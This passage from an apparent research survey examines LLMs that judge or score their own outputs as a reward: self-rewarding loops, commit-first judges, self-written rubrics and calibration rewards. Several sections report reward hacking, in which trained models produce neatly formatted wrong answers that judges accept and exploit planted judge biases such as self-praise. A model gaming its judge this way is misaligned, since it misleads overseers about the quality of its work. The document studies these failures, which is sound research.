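Real stated confidence is close to that extreme. Xia and colleagues measured how much more a score differed between answers with different meanings than between answers with the same meaning. The average was 0.057 for stated confidence and 0.228 for P(True). P(True) also differed considerably more between a right answer and a wrong one than between two right answers or two wrong ones, while stated confidence differed hardly any more. On PopQA, one of their four sets of questions, stated confidence scored 0.98 out of 1 for stability when the task prompt was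 reworded, but its calibration error was 0.61.

### Which features of a prompt matter

Telling the model what form its answer should take has the best-supported effect. Asking for a short guess improved the ranking by token confidence in all five of Kim and Kang's models, by 0.06 to 0.23. This request is part of the task prompt, and it probably works by removing uncertainty about format, not by making the model better at judging itself. Asking for phrases instead of numbers, or changing who appears to have written an answer, clearly changes how high the ratings are, but it is unknown how either affects which of two answers gets the higher rating.

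It is still an assumption that a more specific assessment prompt produces a better score. Nearly all of these experiments asked whether a factual answer was correct, so it was clear what the rating should measure. A request like "Rate this essay" or "rate this picture" is much less clear about this, and none of the experiments compared such a vague request with a precise one. Having the model solve the problem before judging the answer, or giving it a rubric of explicit criteria, changes what the model does when it judges, not just the wording of the prompt.

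## A language model trained on its own verdicts

If a model can judge its own answers, its verdicts can serve as the reward. The best-known early system of this kind comes from Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Rewarding Language Models*. They started with Llama 2 70B, an open model from Meta, and taught it from examples both to follow instructions and to score responses out of 5. Each round of training then had four steps:

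1. A separate, fixed model wrote new prompts.
2. The model in training wrote four responses to each prompt.
3. The same model scored every response three times, and the program averaged the scores.
4. The program paired the best response with the worst and trained the model to prefer the best.

The last step used direct preference optimization (DPO), which raises the probability of the preferred output relative to the rejected one. The updated model then generated and judged the outputs in the next round.

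GPT-4, acting as an outside judge, preferred the model's responses to those of GPT-4 Turbo 9.9% of the time before the first round, 15.4% after it and 20.4% after the second. The model also became a slightly better judge, and its agreement with human rankings rose from 78.7% to 81.7%. But its responses more than doubled in length, which may have made GPT-4 more likely to prefer them. The model gained little in mathematics, and its accuracy on grade-school problems fell from 60.3% to 57.7%. Yuan and colleagues left open whether the model could learn to exploit its own scoring.

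The model's agreement with human rankings depended heavily on the wording of the assessment prompt. Before the model had seen any examples of scoring, its scores matched human rankings on 65.1% of pairs when the prompt awarded one point for each of five criteria, but on only 26.6% when the prompt described five levels of quality. The second figure is so far below 50% probably because the model gave both responses in many pairs the same score, not because it preferred the worse one.

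### Higher approval without higher accuracy

Most of those prompts had no single right answer, so it was hard to tell whether higher scores meant better responses. Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, ran a similar loop on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems with numerical answers. In each round, the main model, a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3, wrote four answers to each of 128 problems and judged them without an answer key. DPO then trained it to prefer answers it had accepted over those it had rejected for the same problem. Zhou checked the final answers against the key only to audit the process, and neither the judge nor the training program had access to the results.

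On 1,319 test problems, the share of answers the model approved rose from 0.716 to 0.938, averaged over three runs. Accuracy went from 0.209 to 0.202.

Training could have raised approval just by making the judge more lenient, so Zhou had the untrained model judge answers from before and after training. On a sample of 128 problems, it accepted 65% of the earlier wrong answers and 89% of the later ones, so the wrong answers themselves had become more convincing. The wrong answers it accepted had also become shorter on average, so the model had not simply learned to pad its text. They were neatly laid out but contained arithmetic errors.

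In a control run, Zhou used the answer key as the reward and kept everything else the same. Approval stayed about level and accuracy rose by 0.03. This is good evidence that the judge's reward caused the rise in approval. But such short training taught the model little mathematics under either reward, so the flat accuracy under the judge's reward is weaker evidence against that reward than it seems.

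### Why the gap depends on accuracy

A judge can make two kinds of error. Let a be the model's accuracy, f the share of wrong answers that the judge accepts, and m the share of right answers that it rejects. Then

approval = a(1 − m) + (1 − a)f,

and subtracting a gives the gap between approval and accuracy:

gap = (1 − a)f − am.

Before training, the model's accuracy (a) was 0.209. It approved 0.651 of its wrong answers (f) and rejected 0.036 of its right ones (m). Approved right answers made up 0.201 of all answers and approved wrong answers 0.515, for an approval rate of 0.716. The gap between approval rate and accuracy was therefore already 0.507, and almost three-quarters of the approved answers were wrong.

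The gap is largest when the judge accepts every answer, right or wrong (m = 0, f = 1). It then equals 1 − a, the share of wrong answers. A judge cannot approve more than 100% of answers, so no experiment could violate this limit, although Zhou calls it falsifiable. An experiment can show how close training comes to the limit.

| Setting | Accuracy before training | Largest possible gap | Gap after training | Wrong answers accepted after training |
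|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, reasoning suppressed | 0.209 | 0.791 | 0.735 | 0.906 |
| Qwen3-8B, reasoning suppressed | 0.320 | 0.680 | 0.620 | 0.930 |
| Qwen3-4B, reasoning allowed | 0.836 | 0.164 | 0.086 | 0.540 |
| Qwen3-4B, TruthfulQA | 0.893 | 0.107 | −0.041 | not reported |

The main result comes from the first row, where Zhou had switched off the model's reasoning mode and told it to return only a final answer and a trace in a fixed format, to lower accuracy without changing the task. With reasoning allowed, the gap was only 0.09. On TruthfulQA, the test of common misconceptions, the gap was slightly negative because the model rejected more right answers than it accepted wrong ones.

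A poor judge can still produce a small gap when few answers are wrong. Even with reasoning allowed, this judge accepted 54% of the wrong answers, but only about one answer in six was wrong. Training on verdicts matters most for problems the model gets right only some of the time, and a judge that accepts about half of the wrong answers gives a weak signal on those problems.

AUROC shows the loss of signal more directly. For a yes-or-no verdict, it equals 0.5 plus half of the share of right answers accepted minus the share of wrong answers accepted, or 0.5 + (right share − wrong share)/2. In the first row's setting, it fell from 0.66 to 0.53 in one run, so the verdicts after training were only slightly better than chance. Both values were calculated from answers pooled across questions.

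### Convincing errors with reasoning allowed

Models also have low accuracy when they can reason freely but the task is hard. Zhou let Qwen3-1.7B reason at length about recent LiveCodeBench programming problems. Without any training, it solved about 30% of them, and its approval rate exceeded its accuracy by 27.5 percentage points. Zhou then automatically selected, from 16 solutions to each problem, one that the model approved. The gap grew to 58.8 points, while 29% of the selected solutions passed the tests, compared with 27% of single attempts. So selecting for approval can find incorrect solutions that the model approves, even without training.

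In *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, Wang (2026) used GRPO to train Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters to write out solutions to grade-school problems. The reward came from separate, fixed judges that answered only Yes or No. With a 3-billion-parameter judge, approval of the smaller model's answers rose from 0.57 to 0.91 while accuracy fell from 0.33 to 0.25. With a 7-billion-parameter judge from the same family, approval rose only from 0.47 to 0.58, and accuracy stayed at 0.33.

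One answer that the larger judge accepted set out every step correctly and then added 5, 8 and 28 to get 31. Training with an answer key under the same recipe raised the larger model's accuracy by 5.4 points but gave the smaller one no detectable gain. The judges were separate models, so their rewards were external, but the results show that a model can learn to make convincing errors even when its reasoning is not suppressed.

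### Second opinions from other models

The obvious remedy is to use a different model as the judge. Zhou had several models judge wrong answers that Qwen3-4B gave before and after it was trained on its own verdicts.

| Judge | Wrong answers accepted before | Wrong answers accepted after |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B itself | 0.651 | 0.906 |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.569 | 0.766 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.480 | 0.568 |
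| Gemma-3-12B | 0.764 | 0.918 |
| Qwen3-4B, Llama and Gemma unanimous | 0.438 | 0.552 |

The model trained only on its own approval, yet its errors became more convincing to every other judge. Even a panel that required all three families to agree accepted 55% of them. The main problem was that each judge accepted so many of the errors. If the judges' mistakes had been unrelated, all three would still have accepted about 0.906 × 0.568 × 0.918 = 47%, so shared blind spots explain only a small part of the result.

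Training against the panel increased the share of wrong answers accepted by all three judges from 41% to 73%. Qwen3-14B, which was not used in the training, also accepted more wrong answers, rising from 56% to 85%.

When Zhou repeated the self-judging experiment with Gemma-3-12B, approval rose by 16 to 21 points in three of five runs and did not rise in the other two.

### Committing to an answer first

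Telling the judge to solve the problem itself before scoring, and to reject the answer if unsure, helped only a little. On the sample of 128 problems, the judge still accepted 71.9% of the trained model's wrong answers.

Zhou then changed the assessment prompt so that the judge still saw the problem and the proposed answer, but had to write "My answer:" and its own solution before comparing the two. It could accept the proposed answer only if they matched. The share of wrong answers it accepted fell from 71.9% to 1.2%. Hiding the proposed answer entirely gave the same low rate on the full test set, where the judge accepted 97% of right answers.

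A judge that solves the problem independently accepts a wrong answer only when it makes the same mistake, so it cannot accept wrong answers at a higher rate than its own error rate. The judge here could solve 93% of the problems, which would limit that rate to about 7%. It accepted 72% of wrong answers, so it was not checking them independently. Zhou attributes this to anchoring, meaning that the proposed answer influences the judge's own.

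Anchoring may not be the whole explanation. The ordinary judge could write at most 256 tokens, and its required format put the score before the explanation, so it may have given a verdict before working through the problem. In the Gemma experiments, the model that solved the problems first had its reasoning mode on and a limit of 2,048 tokens. Comparing the prompts with equal room for reasoning would show how much the commitment itself contributes.

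The method needs a judge that can solve the problem. When Zhou applied it to choosing among 16 programs, the gap fell from 0.378 to 0.227 with Qwen3-8B as the judge, but rose from 0.588 to 0.637 with Qwen3-1.7B, whose own solutions were mostly wrong. The method also needs answers that a program can compare, such as numbers, because two good essays or pictures can have little in common.

Gozel (2026), in *Commit-first LLM judging inherits the judge's own errors*, found in a small study of four coding tasks that making a judge commit to its own solution first can help or hurt. Claude Opus 4.8 judged programs by Claude Sonnet 5, and a search kept the programs with the highest combined scores from the judge and a set of visible tests. On a task about merging intervals, 90 of 96 programs in one run and 93 of 96 in another scored well but failed hidden tests. None did when the judge had to commit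 first. On a task about parsing durations, committing first raised the number from 37 and 41 to 50 and 75, because the judge's own solution was wrong.

Gozel recommends first having the judge attempt the tasks itself and checking its solutions against hidden tests. This takes little effort but requires some outside information, and here the check was only a rough warning. Opus solved the duration task in none of three attempts and the interval task in one, so the perfect result on intervals probably involved some luck.

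When a model judges itself this way, the reward is a form of agreement between two of its own answers. In Zhou's experiment, the model solved about 20% of the problems when writing answers and 93% when judging, so the judge was more like a stronger teacher. A model that reasoned equally well in both roles would repeat more of its own mistakes when judging, and the reward would have the same weakness as a majority vote.

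Zhou also trained Qwen3-4B on verdicts from a judge that solved each problem without seeing the proposed answer. In three runs, that judge accepted none of about 380 wrong answers. Although this change made the reward trustworthy, the model's accuracy in mathematics stayed flat.

### Puzzles that are easy to check

A model's verdicts should be more reliable when checking an answer is much easier than finding one. In the puzzle Countdown, the model must combine given numbers to reach a target, for example 3, 5 and 7 to make 26. Finding 3 × 7 + 5 may take several tries, but checking it takes two steps of arithmetic.

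Simonds, Lopez and colleagues (2025), in *Self Rewarding Self Improving*, trained Qwen2.5-7B on such puzzles with a fixed copy of itself as the judge. The judge saw only the final expression, so a persuasive explanation could not affect its verdict. They tried four assessment prompts. With the three less explicit prompts, the model eventually learned to produce wrong expressions that the judge accepted. With the most explicit prompt, it improved by about 20%, as much as it did when a program checked the arithmetic instead.

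He and colleagues ran a similar experiment with the base versions of Qwen3-1.7B and Qwen3-4B, using 4,000 puzzles for training and 1,000 for testing. Both models became more accurate when rewarded by their own verdicts than when rewarded for high average token probability. Around update 200, the verdicts became less accurate as the model learned to exploit them. Their accuracy then recovered, while the share of expressions that were actually correct kept rising.

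This differs from the collapse that He and colleagues found with rewards based on agreement or token confidence. The reward was still intrinsic, because the model did the checking itself, without a calculator. He and colleagues class self-verification as an external reward because, they argue, a checking procedure stays valid however the model changes. Their accuracy figure for the verdicts stabilised only somewhere above 0.5, so many verdicts may have been wrong.

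The 1.7B base model succeeded with only one of two assessment prompts. The instruction-tuned version succeeded with both, starting above 60% accuracy and ending above 80%. Both prompts asked for explicit checks:

| Feature | Prompt that failed with the base model | Prompt that worked with both models |
|---|---|---|
| Checks the numbers used and the result | yes | yes |
| Lists the permitted operators | no | yes |
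| Orders immediate rejection of missing or invalid expressions | no | yes |
| Forbids the judge to look for a different expression | no | yes |

So the difference was not between a vague prompt and a precise one. He and colleagues conclude that the ability to follow instructions is key, which fits the instruction-tuned model's success with both prompts. For the base model, the instruction to reject invalid expressions immediately may have closed an easy loophole, but they did not test the added instructions separately. A model must also be able to carry out the checks it is given, so the same list would help little with a mathematics problem that the judge could not solve.

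### A judge, an answer key and the model's own agreement

A judge can also do harm by rejecting correct answers. Yue and Vance (2026), in *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, compared several rewards in 814 training runs, each with 750 questions. Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B learned to answer short factual questions or reply "I don't know". An accepted answer earned 1, a rejected one 0, and "I don't know" 0.5.

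The judges were separate models, so only one of the rewards was intrinsic. For this reward, Yue and Vance sampled 32 answers to each question from the untrained model. If at least 20 agreed, they treated that answer as correct. Otherwise, they rewarded only "I don't know."

The table gives results for PopQA, a set of questions about well-known people, places and works. The score is the reward recomputed with the true answers. A score of 100 means every answer is right, and each "I don't know" counts as 50. The last two columns show how often the trained models refused to name capitals of former states, such as Yugoslavia, that they had named correctly before training. None of these test questions appeared in training.

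| Source of reward | Score, Qwen | Score, Llama | Capitals refused, Qwen | Capitals refused, Llama |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| no training | 65.3 | 80.7 | – | – |
| answer key | 71.4 | 83.7 | 0% | 2% |
| model's own agreement | 71.2 | 82.9 | 9% | 11% |
| Qwen3.5-9B as judge, default threshold | 65.5 | 81.7 | 0% | 0% |
| the same judge, strict threshold | 66.9 | 69.0 | 82% | 98% |

With the default threshold, the judge accepted so many wrong answers that the models learned to answer nearly everything. Raising the threshold until the judge accepted only 35% of answers taught them to abstain, but not always on the right questions. The training set contained 12 capitals of former states that Llama could name correctly, and the strict judge rejected 11 of them. It rejected "Rome" for the Roman Republic even though it gave that answer a 96% probability of being right, because the threshold was above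 98%.

Yue and Vance confirmed the cause by changing only the verdicts on those 12 answers. They used a grader that accepted as many answers as the answer key did. Llama refused to name 5% of the unseen capitals when the grader accepted all 12 answers and 90% when it rejected them all. Models trained with the strict judge could still name 94% of the capitals they had refused when the researchers blocked the words "I don't know". A majority vote of five judges caused nearly the same loss because the judges were unsure of the same answers.

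By contrast, feedback on individual answers hardly affected answers to new questions. Even models trained with the answer key were no better at choosing which questions to answer than the untrained model when it sampled 32 answers per question and abstained where they disagreed most. The knowledge in the key added about one correct answer per hundred questions.

This helps explain why the model's own agreement did nearly as well as the answer key, trailing it by 0.2 points on average over two models and three sets of questions. The key was also a weak standard. On one set, it rejected more than a third of the right answers because their wording differed from the reference, and training with it left Llama slightly worse than before. A stronger judge, Claude Sonnet 5.5, beat the model's own agreement by 2.0 points on average.

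The agreement reward was also safer than the majority votes that led to collapse in other experiments. Yue and Vance set the votes before training and kept them fixed, so the model could not raise its reward by giving the same answer to every question. A fairly strong penalty also kept it close to the untrained model.

Calibration matters here, unlike in ordinary GRPO training, because "I don't know" earns a fixed reward of 0.5. The agreement threshold should be near the level at which the model's answers are right half the time. For five of the six combinations of model and question set, that level was between 8 and 23 matching answers out of 32. For Qwen on trivia questions it was 29, because the model often repeated the same wrong answer. With the threshold at 20, that model learned to answer too often instead of saying "I don't know", and it scored 3.4 points below one trained with the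 answer key. Raising the threshold to 27 closed the gap, but finding the right threshold requires a sample of questions with known answers.

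## Models that write the criteria by which they score themselves

In *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria*, Chen, Han and colleagues (2026) trace rubrics (lists of explicit criteria) to educational measurement. They distinguish rubrics that grade several aspects of quality from rubrics made of yes-or-no questions. Both kinds replace one overall verdict, which models can learn to exploit, with several narrower ones. If the model in training also writes the rubric, its own judgment of quality shapes both the criteria and the score.

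### From criteria to a reward

Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, used rubrics to train a model in medicine and science, where many questions have no answer that a program can check. With w_j for the weight of criterion j, and c_j equal to 1 if the output meets it and 0 if not, one version of their reward is

reward = Σ w_j c_j / Σ w_j.

One of their questions asks how much sodium bicarbonate a 65 kg patient with dangerously acidic blood should get in the first four hours. A standard formula gives 780 milliequivalents (mEq), but the reference answer recommends about 150 at first, because correcting the acidity too quickly is risky. The table applies shortened versions of six of the seven criteria to two invented answers. Answer A calculates 780 mEq and recommends giving all of it. Answer B recommends 150 mEq and explains why, but shows no calculation.

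| Criterion | Weight | A | B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uses the standard formula | 1.0 | yes | no |
| Recommends about 150 mEq | 1.0 | no | yes |
| Explains why the first dose is only partial | 0.7 | no | yes |
| Uses the patient's weight and blood values | 0.7 | yes | no |
| Interprets the acidity as severe | 0.3 | yes | no |
| Does not recommend the full dose without a warning | 0.9 | no | yes |

A scores 2.0 / 4.6, or 0.43, and B scores 2.6 / 4.6, or 0.57. B, the safer answer, scores higher, but the answer with the overdose still gets almost half the credit.

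The reward in these experiments was external, because OpenAI models wrote the criteria and judged the answers of the model being trained, Qwen2.5-7B. Training with rubrics raised the score on HealthBench, a set of clinical conversations, by up to 31% in relative terms compared with training on an overall rating out of ten from the same judge. In the best version, the judge read the rubric and then gave one overall rating, instead of using the formula. A fixed list of general criteria, such as being concise, did worse than a list written for each question.

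Gunjal and colleagues also varied what the writer of the criteria knew, and tested the resulting models on 1,000 HealthBench prompts:

| Reward | Score (%) |
|---|---|
| overall rating | 23.9 |
| overall rating, judge sees a reference answer | 31.7 |
| rubric written without a reference answer | 32.0 |
| rubric written with a reference answer | 35.9 |
| rubric written by people | 34.8 |

The bicarbonate example shows why the reference answer helps. Without it, the model writing the rubric has to know the safe dose to make it a criterion. The size of that model mattered less. Without reference answers, rubrics from a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model led to a score of 31.9%, compared with 34.2% for rubrics from GPT-4o. This is encouraging for self-written criteria, although a stronger model still applied them.

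### An agent that grades its own subtasks

In the experiments of Lyu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Evaluating Recursive Agents*, one model both writes and applies the criteria. They trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on TextCraft-Synth, a text-based game about crafting items. To make a target item, the agent looks up recipes and can hand the components over to copies of itself, which can delegate further. Each delegation works as follows:

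1. The delegating agent writes a few criteria for the subtask, with weights that add up to 1.
2. The program freezes the criteria before the copy starts work, so the agent can't fit them to the result.
3. Once the copy has finished, the same model scores each criterion between 0 and 1 in a separate call.
4. The copy's reward is the weighted sum of these scores, or zero if it did not complete the subtask.

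The top-level agent gets its reward from the game, which checks whether it made the target item. Training therefore uses some outside information, even though the criteria for every subtask are self-written.

Lyu and colleagues compared several writers and scorers, including Kimi, a much larger model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Each success rate is an average over three training runs.

| Who writes the criteria | Who applies them | Success (%) |
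|---|---|---|
| the model, one rubric for all subtasks | the model | 67.77 |
| the model, a new rubric per subtask | the model | 72.26 |
| Kimi | the model | 71.41 |
| Kimi | Kimi | 73.10 |
| the model, after training in writing rubrics | the model | 74.84 |

Criteria adapted to the subtask beat the fixed rubric by 4.49 points. They came within 0.84 points of the result with Kimi's criteria and scores, a gap smaller than the variation between runs. The model was trained on the scores in every row, but in the first four it was not trained to write rubrics.

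The same model wrote and applied the criteria in the first two rows, so this is fairly direct evidence that specific criteria make a better reward. It is weaker evidence that they rank attempts better. GRPO would compare a group of attempts at the same subtask, but the program can't do this because every tree of subtasks is different. Instead, it subtracts the average success of other attempts at the whole task. A rubric that is too generous would then reinforce almost every attempt, which may be why the fixed rubric did worse.

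Specific criteria did not outperform plain yes-or-no judgments in a second game, TextWorld-Sync, in which several agents share a kitchen. The model succeeded 51.10% of the time with criteria it wrote itself for each subtask, and 51.93% of the time when an outside model judged each subtask yes or no.

### Training the rubric writer

The last row of the table required more outside information. Lyu and colleagues copied the state of the game at the moment of delegation and had the model attempt the same subtask eight times. A program checked which attempts succeeded. For every pair of a successful attempt i and a failed attempt j, with rubric scores s_i and s_j, the penalty is

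max(0, δ − s_i + s_j).

The penalty is zero if the success outscores the failure by at least a margin δ. With a margin of 0.2, scores of 0.7 for the success and 0.6 for the failure give a penalty of 0.1, and swapping the scores raises it to 0.3. This comes close to training the model directly for within-prompt concordance. Lyu and colleagues avoided using success on the whole task as the signal because the same model writes the rubric and does the work, so it could learn to inflate its scores.

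Training the writer raised average success from 72.26% to 74.84%, with all of the gain on the two hardest levels. This gain is less than twice the standard deviation between the three trained runs, so it is fairly weak evidence of an improvement. The number of checks by the program rose from about 20,000 to 367,000. The evidence is clearer in the kitchen game, with a rise from 51.10% to 60.26%, using labels from an outside language model.

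Lyu and colleagues also tried adding a label-free reward for rubrics that spread the scores of different attempts widely. The success rate fell to 65.77%, lower than with no training in writing rubrics. Spread is a poor guide because a rubric that ranks the attempts in reverse order can spread their scores just as widely.

### Criteria for mathematical reasoning

*Reinforcing Chain-of-Thought Reasoning with Self-Evolving Rubrics* (Sheng, Ma and colleagues, 2026) introduces RLCER, a method in which a model writes criteria for its own mathematical reasoning, such as avoiding tangents, and a separate, fixed model checks which solutions meet them. In one run, Sheng and colleagues rewarded solutions only for meeting the criteria, not for the final answer. Accuracy on two sets of competition problems rose steadily, whereas with random rewards it did not improve and at one point dropped suddenly.

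RLCER still needs labels, because a criterion counts only if meeting it has a correlation above 0.2 with a correct final answer across the model's attempts at that question. Suppose four of eight attempts are right. If three right attempts and one wrong one meet a criterion, the correlation is 0.5 and the criterion counts. If one right attempt and three wrong ones meet it, the correlation is −0.5 and the program discards it.

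The program then rewards the same attempts it used for this filter. Even a meaningless criterion that passes the filter by luck would therefore favour right answers, as long as its weight is positive. Random rewards do not control for this. A better control would put random criteria through the same filter.

The full method adds the criteria to an ordinary answer-key reward. Compared with the answer key alone, this raised the accuracy of an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model from 34.8% to 37.5% on AIME 2024 and from 84.5% to 86.4% on AMC 2023. The AIME gain is less than one question out of 30. The 4-billion-parameter model did not improve on AIME 2024 and gained 2.4 points on AMC.

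Sheng and colleagues also rewarded the model for the share of its criteria that passed the filter. The correlation between meeting the criteria and being right then increased during training. Without this reward, the correlation stayed flat, and the criteria became easier for the model to satisfy as training went on.

### Criteria and answer in one output

In *Think-with-Rubrics*, Yu, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model to write a list of criteria and then an answer that meets them, in one output. A separately trained model checked the answer against the list. They compared rewards for meeting the model's own criteria with rewards for meeting reference criteria from an existing dataset.

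The first column of results averages scores on three instruction-following tests. The second gives the share of expert criteria that the answers met on open-ended tasks. For the third, another model used the trained model's criteria as a guide for picking the best of several answers.

| Reward | Following instructions | Open-ended tasks | Use as a judging guide |
|---|---|---|---|
| before reinforcement learning | 53.2 | – | 71.7 |
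| reference criteria | 56.8 | 47.8 | 74.6 |
| own criteria | 57.2 | 43.0 | 68.1 |
| both | 57.9 | 50.1 | 73.6 |

On instruction-following tasks, the model's own criteria worked as well as the reference criteria. Many of those prompts include explicit requirements, such as a certain format, so the model can write the criteria partly by restating the prompt. On open-ended tasks, where the model has to work out what a good answer needs, its own criteria helped less. They were also a worse guide for judging after training than before.

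Yu and colleagues conclude that rewarding answers for meeting self-written criteria mainly makes them consistent with the model's own standard. On one test, consistency rose from 58.9 to 69.0, but it rose almost as high, to 68.7, with the reference criteria alone. So the clearer difference between the two rewards is that only the reference criteria improved the model's standard.

Rewards are also hard to compare across outputs, because each output in a group comes with its own rubric. An answer that meets eight of ten demanding criteria gets a lower reward than one that meets ten trivial ones. Lyu and colleagues avoid this by not rewarding the writer of the criteria for the scores they produce. Yu and colleagues add a reward for writing roughly ten criteria, though a model could still earn it with ten trivial ones. When they removed this reward, the average number of criteria on open-ended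 tasks fell from 8.3 to 4.5, and the share of expert criteria met fell from 50.1% to 45.6%.

### When the writer is wrong about quality

A model that misjudges quality may also write the wrong criteria. The survey *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025) warns that a rubric without an important requirement can make the reward misleading, even when the feedback is fluent. In the bicarbonate example, deleting the last criterion raises answer A's score to 0.54 and lowers B's to 0.46, so training would favour the answer with the overdose. A model that does not know the danger would probably make the mistake in its answers and also omit the criterion that would catch it. Making a judge commit to its own answer before it scores others has the same weakness when the judge can't solve the problem.

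One remedy is to have the model search for evidence about a question before it writes the criteria, as in *Deep Research as Rubric for Reinforcement Learning* (Mei, Gu and colleagues, 2026). After each round of training, the updated model writes the criteria for the next round. An 8-billion-parameter model's score on MMLU-Pro, a broad exam, rose from 73.8% to 77.5% after the first round, then fell to 74.3% and recovered to 78.0%.

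The dip in the second round suggests that criteria may be too specific. The share of rubrics with numerical thresholds had just jumped from 4% to 42%, and Mei and colleagues think the criteria had become too narrow. The best number of criteria depended on the task. Rubrics with five to eight criteria gave better results on expert exams than rubrics with 40 to 50 (72.8 against 69.0), but slightly worse ones on research tasks (48.7 against 50.6).

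More rounds led to collapse. With a 30-billion-parameter model, the average score on research tasks fell from 51.3 to 22.7 in the fourth round, and training failed completely in the fifth. The share of rewards at or near 0 or 1, which can be measured without labels, had already risen from 5% in the second round to 20% in the third. A 14-billion-parameter model followed the same pattern, but two models are too few to show that such a rise reliably predicts collapse.

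### Exploiting a biased judge

Even good criteria can fail if the judge is biased. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Hao and colleagues, 2026) planted biases to measure their effect. The researchers trained Qwen3-4B with GRPO on rubric scores from a larger Qwen model. A second judge added 0.5 to the score of any answer with a chosen feature, such as certain words, a blessing, a set format or self-praise. The researchers used the score without the bonus to measure quality.

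The model exploited the planted bias in six of eight runs across two datasets. Self-praise did the most damage in medicine, where the model trained with that bias scored 36.1 on HealthBench, compared with 42.8 before training and 47.4 after training without a planted bias.

Self-praise, the most harmful bias, also took the longest to appear, at around update 460, so a shorter run would have made it look safe. Blessings took over at around update 68. Wang and colleagues explain the difference by how often each feature occurs in good answers early in training. Blessings were about as common in good answers as in bad ones, so training on quality did not suppress them, but the odds of self-praise were only about half as high in good answers.

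A bonus of 0.5 is large, and a real judge's biases are presumably weaker and less consistent. But features that were rarer in good answers also took longer to appear when the researchers set the bonus to 0.3 or 1.0. The judges were separate from the model being trained, so the experiments do not cover a judge whose biases change along with the model.

### Self-critique in a commercial model

Moonshot AI's technical report *Kimi K2* (2025) describes reinforcement learning that combines checkable rewards with a "self-critique rubric reward", so that the model also learns from evaluating its own outputs. According to Kimi's website, the model acts as its own critic on tasks without a checkable answer, such as writing a research report.

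The self-critique relies partly on external signals. According to *Kimi K2*, Nain's summary of the technical report, the critic compares pairs of responses against several rubrics, some written by people. Moonshot first trained the critic on preference data and keeps refining it during reinforcement learning with results on checkable tasks. Lyu and colleagues also used verified outcomes to improve the evaluator, but their training targeted the writing of criteria, while Moonshot's targets the critic that applies them.

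Other systems have similar safeguards. According to the survey *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026), Rubicon combines criteria from people and models with defences against recurring exploits. A DigitalOcean tutorial lists rules for Kimi K2 against opening with praise or justifying the response, which should block some of the simplest ways to flatter a judge.

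## Training stated confidence against known answers

Untrained models mostly overstate their confidence, and the number changes with the wording of the request. Where the right answers to some tasks are known, training can use them to correct the number, and the model might then judge its own output better on tasks without an answer key. The best-known attempt is RLCR, short for reinforcement learning with calibration rewards, from Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*. The model reasons about a question, gives an answer, analyses how uncertain it is and writes a confidence q between 0 and 1. With y equal to 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one,

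reward = y − (q − y)².

The subtracted part is the squared error that the Brier score averages.

### Why the formula favours honesty

If the answer has a probability p of being right, the expected reward is

p − p(1 − q)² − (1 − p)q² = p² − (q − p)².

The expected reward is highest when the stated confidence, q, equals the probability of being correct, p. If p is 0.7, the expected reward is 0.49 for stating 0.7, 0.45 for stating 0.5 and 0.40 for stating 1.0. Stating the true probability gives an expected reward of p², which grows with p, so the model also maximizes this by giving the answer most likely to be correct.

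The reward for correctness is essential. With the squared error alone, answers with an accurate stated confidence of 70% would earn −0.21 on average, while nonsense with a stated confidence of 0 would earn 0, the highest possible score.

### Large gains in calibration, smaller ones in ranking

Damani and colleagues used GRPO to train Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 HotpotQA questions, which require combining facts from two paragraphs. They removed none, one or both of those paragraphs from the supplied text to vary how much relevant information the model had. They rewarded a comparison model only for correctness. The last three columns are averages over six question sets outside the training data.

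| Training and source of confidence | HotpotQA accuracy (%) | AUROC | ECE | Other sets, accuracy (%) | AUROC | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| none, stated | 39.7 | 0.54 | 0.53 | 53.3 | 0.54 | 0.40 |
| correctness, stated | 63.0 | 0.50 | 0.37 | 53.9 | 0.50 | 0.46 |
| correctness, token probabilities | 63.0 | 0.72 | 0.36 | 53.9 | 0.60 | 0.42 |
| correctness, separate trained classifier | 63.0 | 0.66 | 0.07 | 53.9 | 0.58 | 0.24 |
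| RLCR, stated | 62.1 | 0.69 | 0.03 | 56.2 | 0.68 | 0.21 |

RLCR nearly eliminated expected calibration error (ECE) on HotpotQA with almost no loss of accuracy. However, a model could achieve most of that improvement without telling its right answers from its wrong ones. A model that is right 62% of the time and always writes "62%" has an ECE of zero and a Brier score of 0.24. RLCR's Brier score was 0.21, compared with 0.37 for the model trained on correctness alone, so always writing "62%" would have achieved about five-sixths of the improvement in Brier score.

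A reward needs to rank answers well, and the results for ranking are more mixed. The answer's token probabilities, without any confidence training, ranked HotpotQA answers slightly better than RLCR's stated confidence did, but RLCR's stated confidence was better on the other question sets. When Damani and colleagues trained on mathematics instead, AUROC was 0.67 on mathematics and 0.60 elsewhere.

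A more elaborate assessment prompt was a poor substitute for RLCR training. Telling the model trained on correctness to analyse its uncertainty before stating its confidence lowered its ECE only from 0.37 to 0.34, while the RLCR model reached 0.09 even when told to skip the analysis.

### Formulas that teach a model to give up

In July 2026, Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*, compared 13 formulas. They write f(c) for the reward for a right answer with confidence c, and g(c) for the reward for a wrong one. The model has no incentive to answer wrongly on purpose if

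- f never falls and g never rises as confidence increases,
- f′(c)/(c − 1) = g′(c)/c at every c, which makes the true probability the best number to state,
- f is at least as high as g when confidence is close to 0.

RLCR only just meets the third condition, because right and wrong answers both earn 0 at zero confidence. Doubling the weight of the squared error violates the condition, since a right answer with zero confidence then earns −1 while a wrong one still earns 0. A model that states its true probability p of being right then earns p(2p − 1) on average, which is negative when p is below 50%. An educated guess with a 40% chance of being right has an expected reward of −0.08, so the model does better by writing "Unknown" with a confidence of 0, which earns 0.

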